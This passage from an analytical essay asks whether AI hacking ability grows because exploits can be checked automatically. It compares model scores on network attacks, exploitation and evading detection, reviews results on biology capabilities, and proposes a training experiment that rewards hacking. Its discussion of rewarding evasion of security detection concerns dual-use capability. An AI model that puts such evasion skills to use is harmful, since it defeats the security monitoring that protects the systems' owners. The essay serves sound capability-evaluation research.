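Comparing hacking with online persuasion could help show whether hacking's growth is better explained by its being digital or by automatic checking. Both are digital, and models have seen an enormous amount of persuasive writing, but no program can tell whether an attempt at persuasion worked. Persuasion should therefore have grown about as fast as hacking if being digital is what matters, and more slowly if checking is. Nobody has measured how fast persuasion grew, so the most useful comparison for testing the two explanations is missing. Models did go from roughly matching ordinary people to beating debate champions within a few years, which at least shows that a skill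 can improve a lot without automatic checking.

### Testing the idea inside each field

Comparing skills within one field avoids the problem of incompatible units. If automatic checking drives progress, AI should improve faster at breaking into systems than at staying hidden or judging what matters. In biology, it should improve faster at design work on a computer than at laboratory work.

Irregular's tests of three OpenAI models provide the best check of the first prediction:

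| Skill | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 86% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 51% | 52% |

The two break-in skills rose to the top of the scale in about seven months, while evasion didn't improve. Irregular may have changed its tasks or tools between the tests, but that is unlikely to explain such a clear difference.

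The result fits the prediction, but Irregular can score evasion too, so developers could presumably reward it. A reliable check makes a reward possible, but progress seems to depend on which skills developers choose to reward. They have good commercial reasons to reward programming and none to reward hiding from security software. If they began to reward evasion, it might improve as quickly as the other two skills.

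There is less evidence on judgement. In April, human experts agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, according to Carlini and colleagues. In the much larger sample from May, only 62.4% of the findings rated high or critical deserved such a rating. Neither result tests the prediction, which is about growth, because nobody has tracked successive models' judgement on the same set of flaws.

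The difference between finding and exploiting flaws fits the automatic checking explanation fairly well. A program can confirm that an exploit works, but it can't show that a model has missed a flaw. Epoch AI found a clear jump with Mythos Preview only in exploitation, though a jump in discovery could have gone undetected because there are few hard tests for it.

Results in biology are mixed. Some computer-based skills have improved quickly. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 10.2 points higher than Opus 4.8 on working out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements and 7.7 points higher on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Programs can check such answers against results scientists have already recorded. But Anthropic still found important limitations in long research tasks.

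Other results go against the prediction. In 2025, models beat experts by almost 90% at troubleshooting laboratory work, which takes practical judgement. But they still failed to assemble a complete plasmid sequence, even though that task is done entirely on a computer and a program could compare the result with the correct sequence. GPT-6 Astra was also no better than its predecessor at predicting whether variants of a gene-therapy virus would assemble, even though its predictions could be checked against recorded measurements.

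A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that troubleshooting questions can have answer keys, so they are checkable too. That is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If a recorded answer is enough, most exam questions in any subject are checkable, including the many in biology. Laboratory work can't settle the point either, because there has been only one large public trial, so growth can't be measured.

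### The experiment that would settle it

A controlled training comparison could separate these causes. A developer would make four copies of one pretrained model and give them different kinds of practice. Copies B, C and D would get the same amount of computing.

| Copy | Practice | Who or what decides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | – |
| B | Ordinary coding | Automatic tests |
| C | Coding and hacking | Automatic tests and an exploit verifier |
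| D | The same coding and hacking tasks as C | Automatic tests for coding, a language model's opinion for hacking |

All four would then attempt hacking tasks they had not seen in training. Suppose A scores 20%, B 50%, C 60% and D 57%. Ordinary coding practice would account for 30 of the 40 points that C gained over A, and hacking practice for the other ten. Only three of those ten would depend on checking exploits automatically, because D gained the other seven with a less reliable judge. If B scored 25% instead, hacking practice would account for most of C's gain.

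The developer would need to repeat each kind of training several times to rule out luck, and to use a large model, since small ones may learn differently. Also testing the models on evasion would show whether training them to break into systems makes them better at avoiding detection. A parallel experiment in biology could reward one copy of a model for matching recorded measurements and another for earning an expert judge's approval.

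Researchers have run parts of this experiment on small models. Xiaomi's experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model showed that practising hacking made the model better at it. But the gains described earlier are only in the area each copy practised, so they don't include how much the coding copy improved at hacking, which would be the key figure here. Normann and colleagues' study of privilege escalation did not include a copy that practised ordinary coding or one with a less reliable judge.

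None of the announcements about GPT-5.3-Codex, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 or Opus 5 includes this kind of comparison. The companies may have made one privately. Anthropic presumably compared versions of Opus 4.7 with and without its attempt to reduce cyber ability, and publishing those results would show how far hacking ability can be separated from programming ability in a large model.
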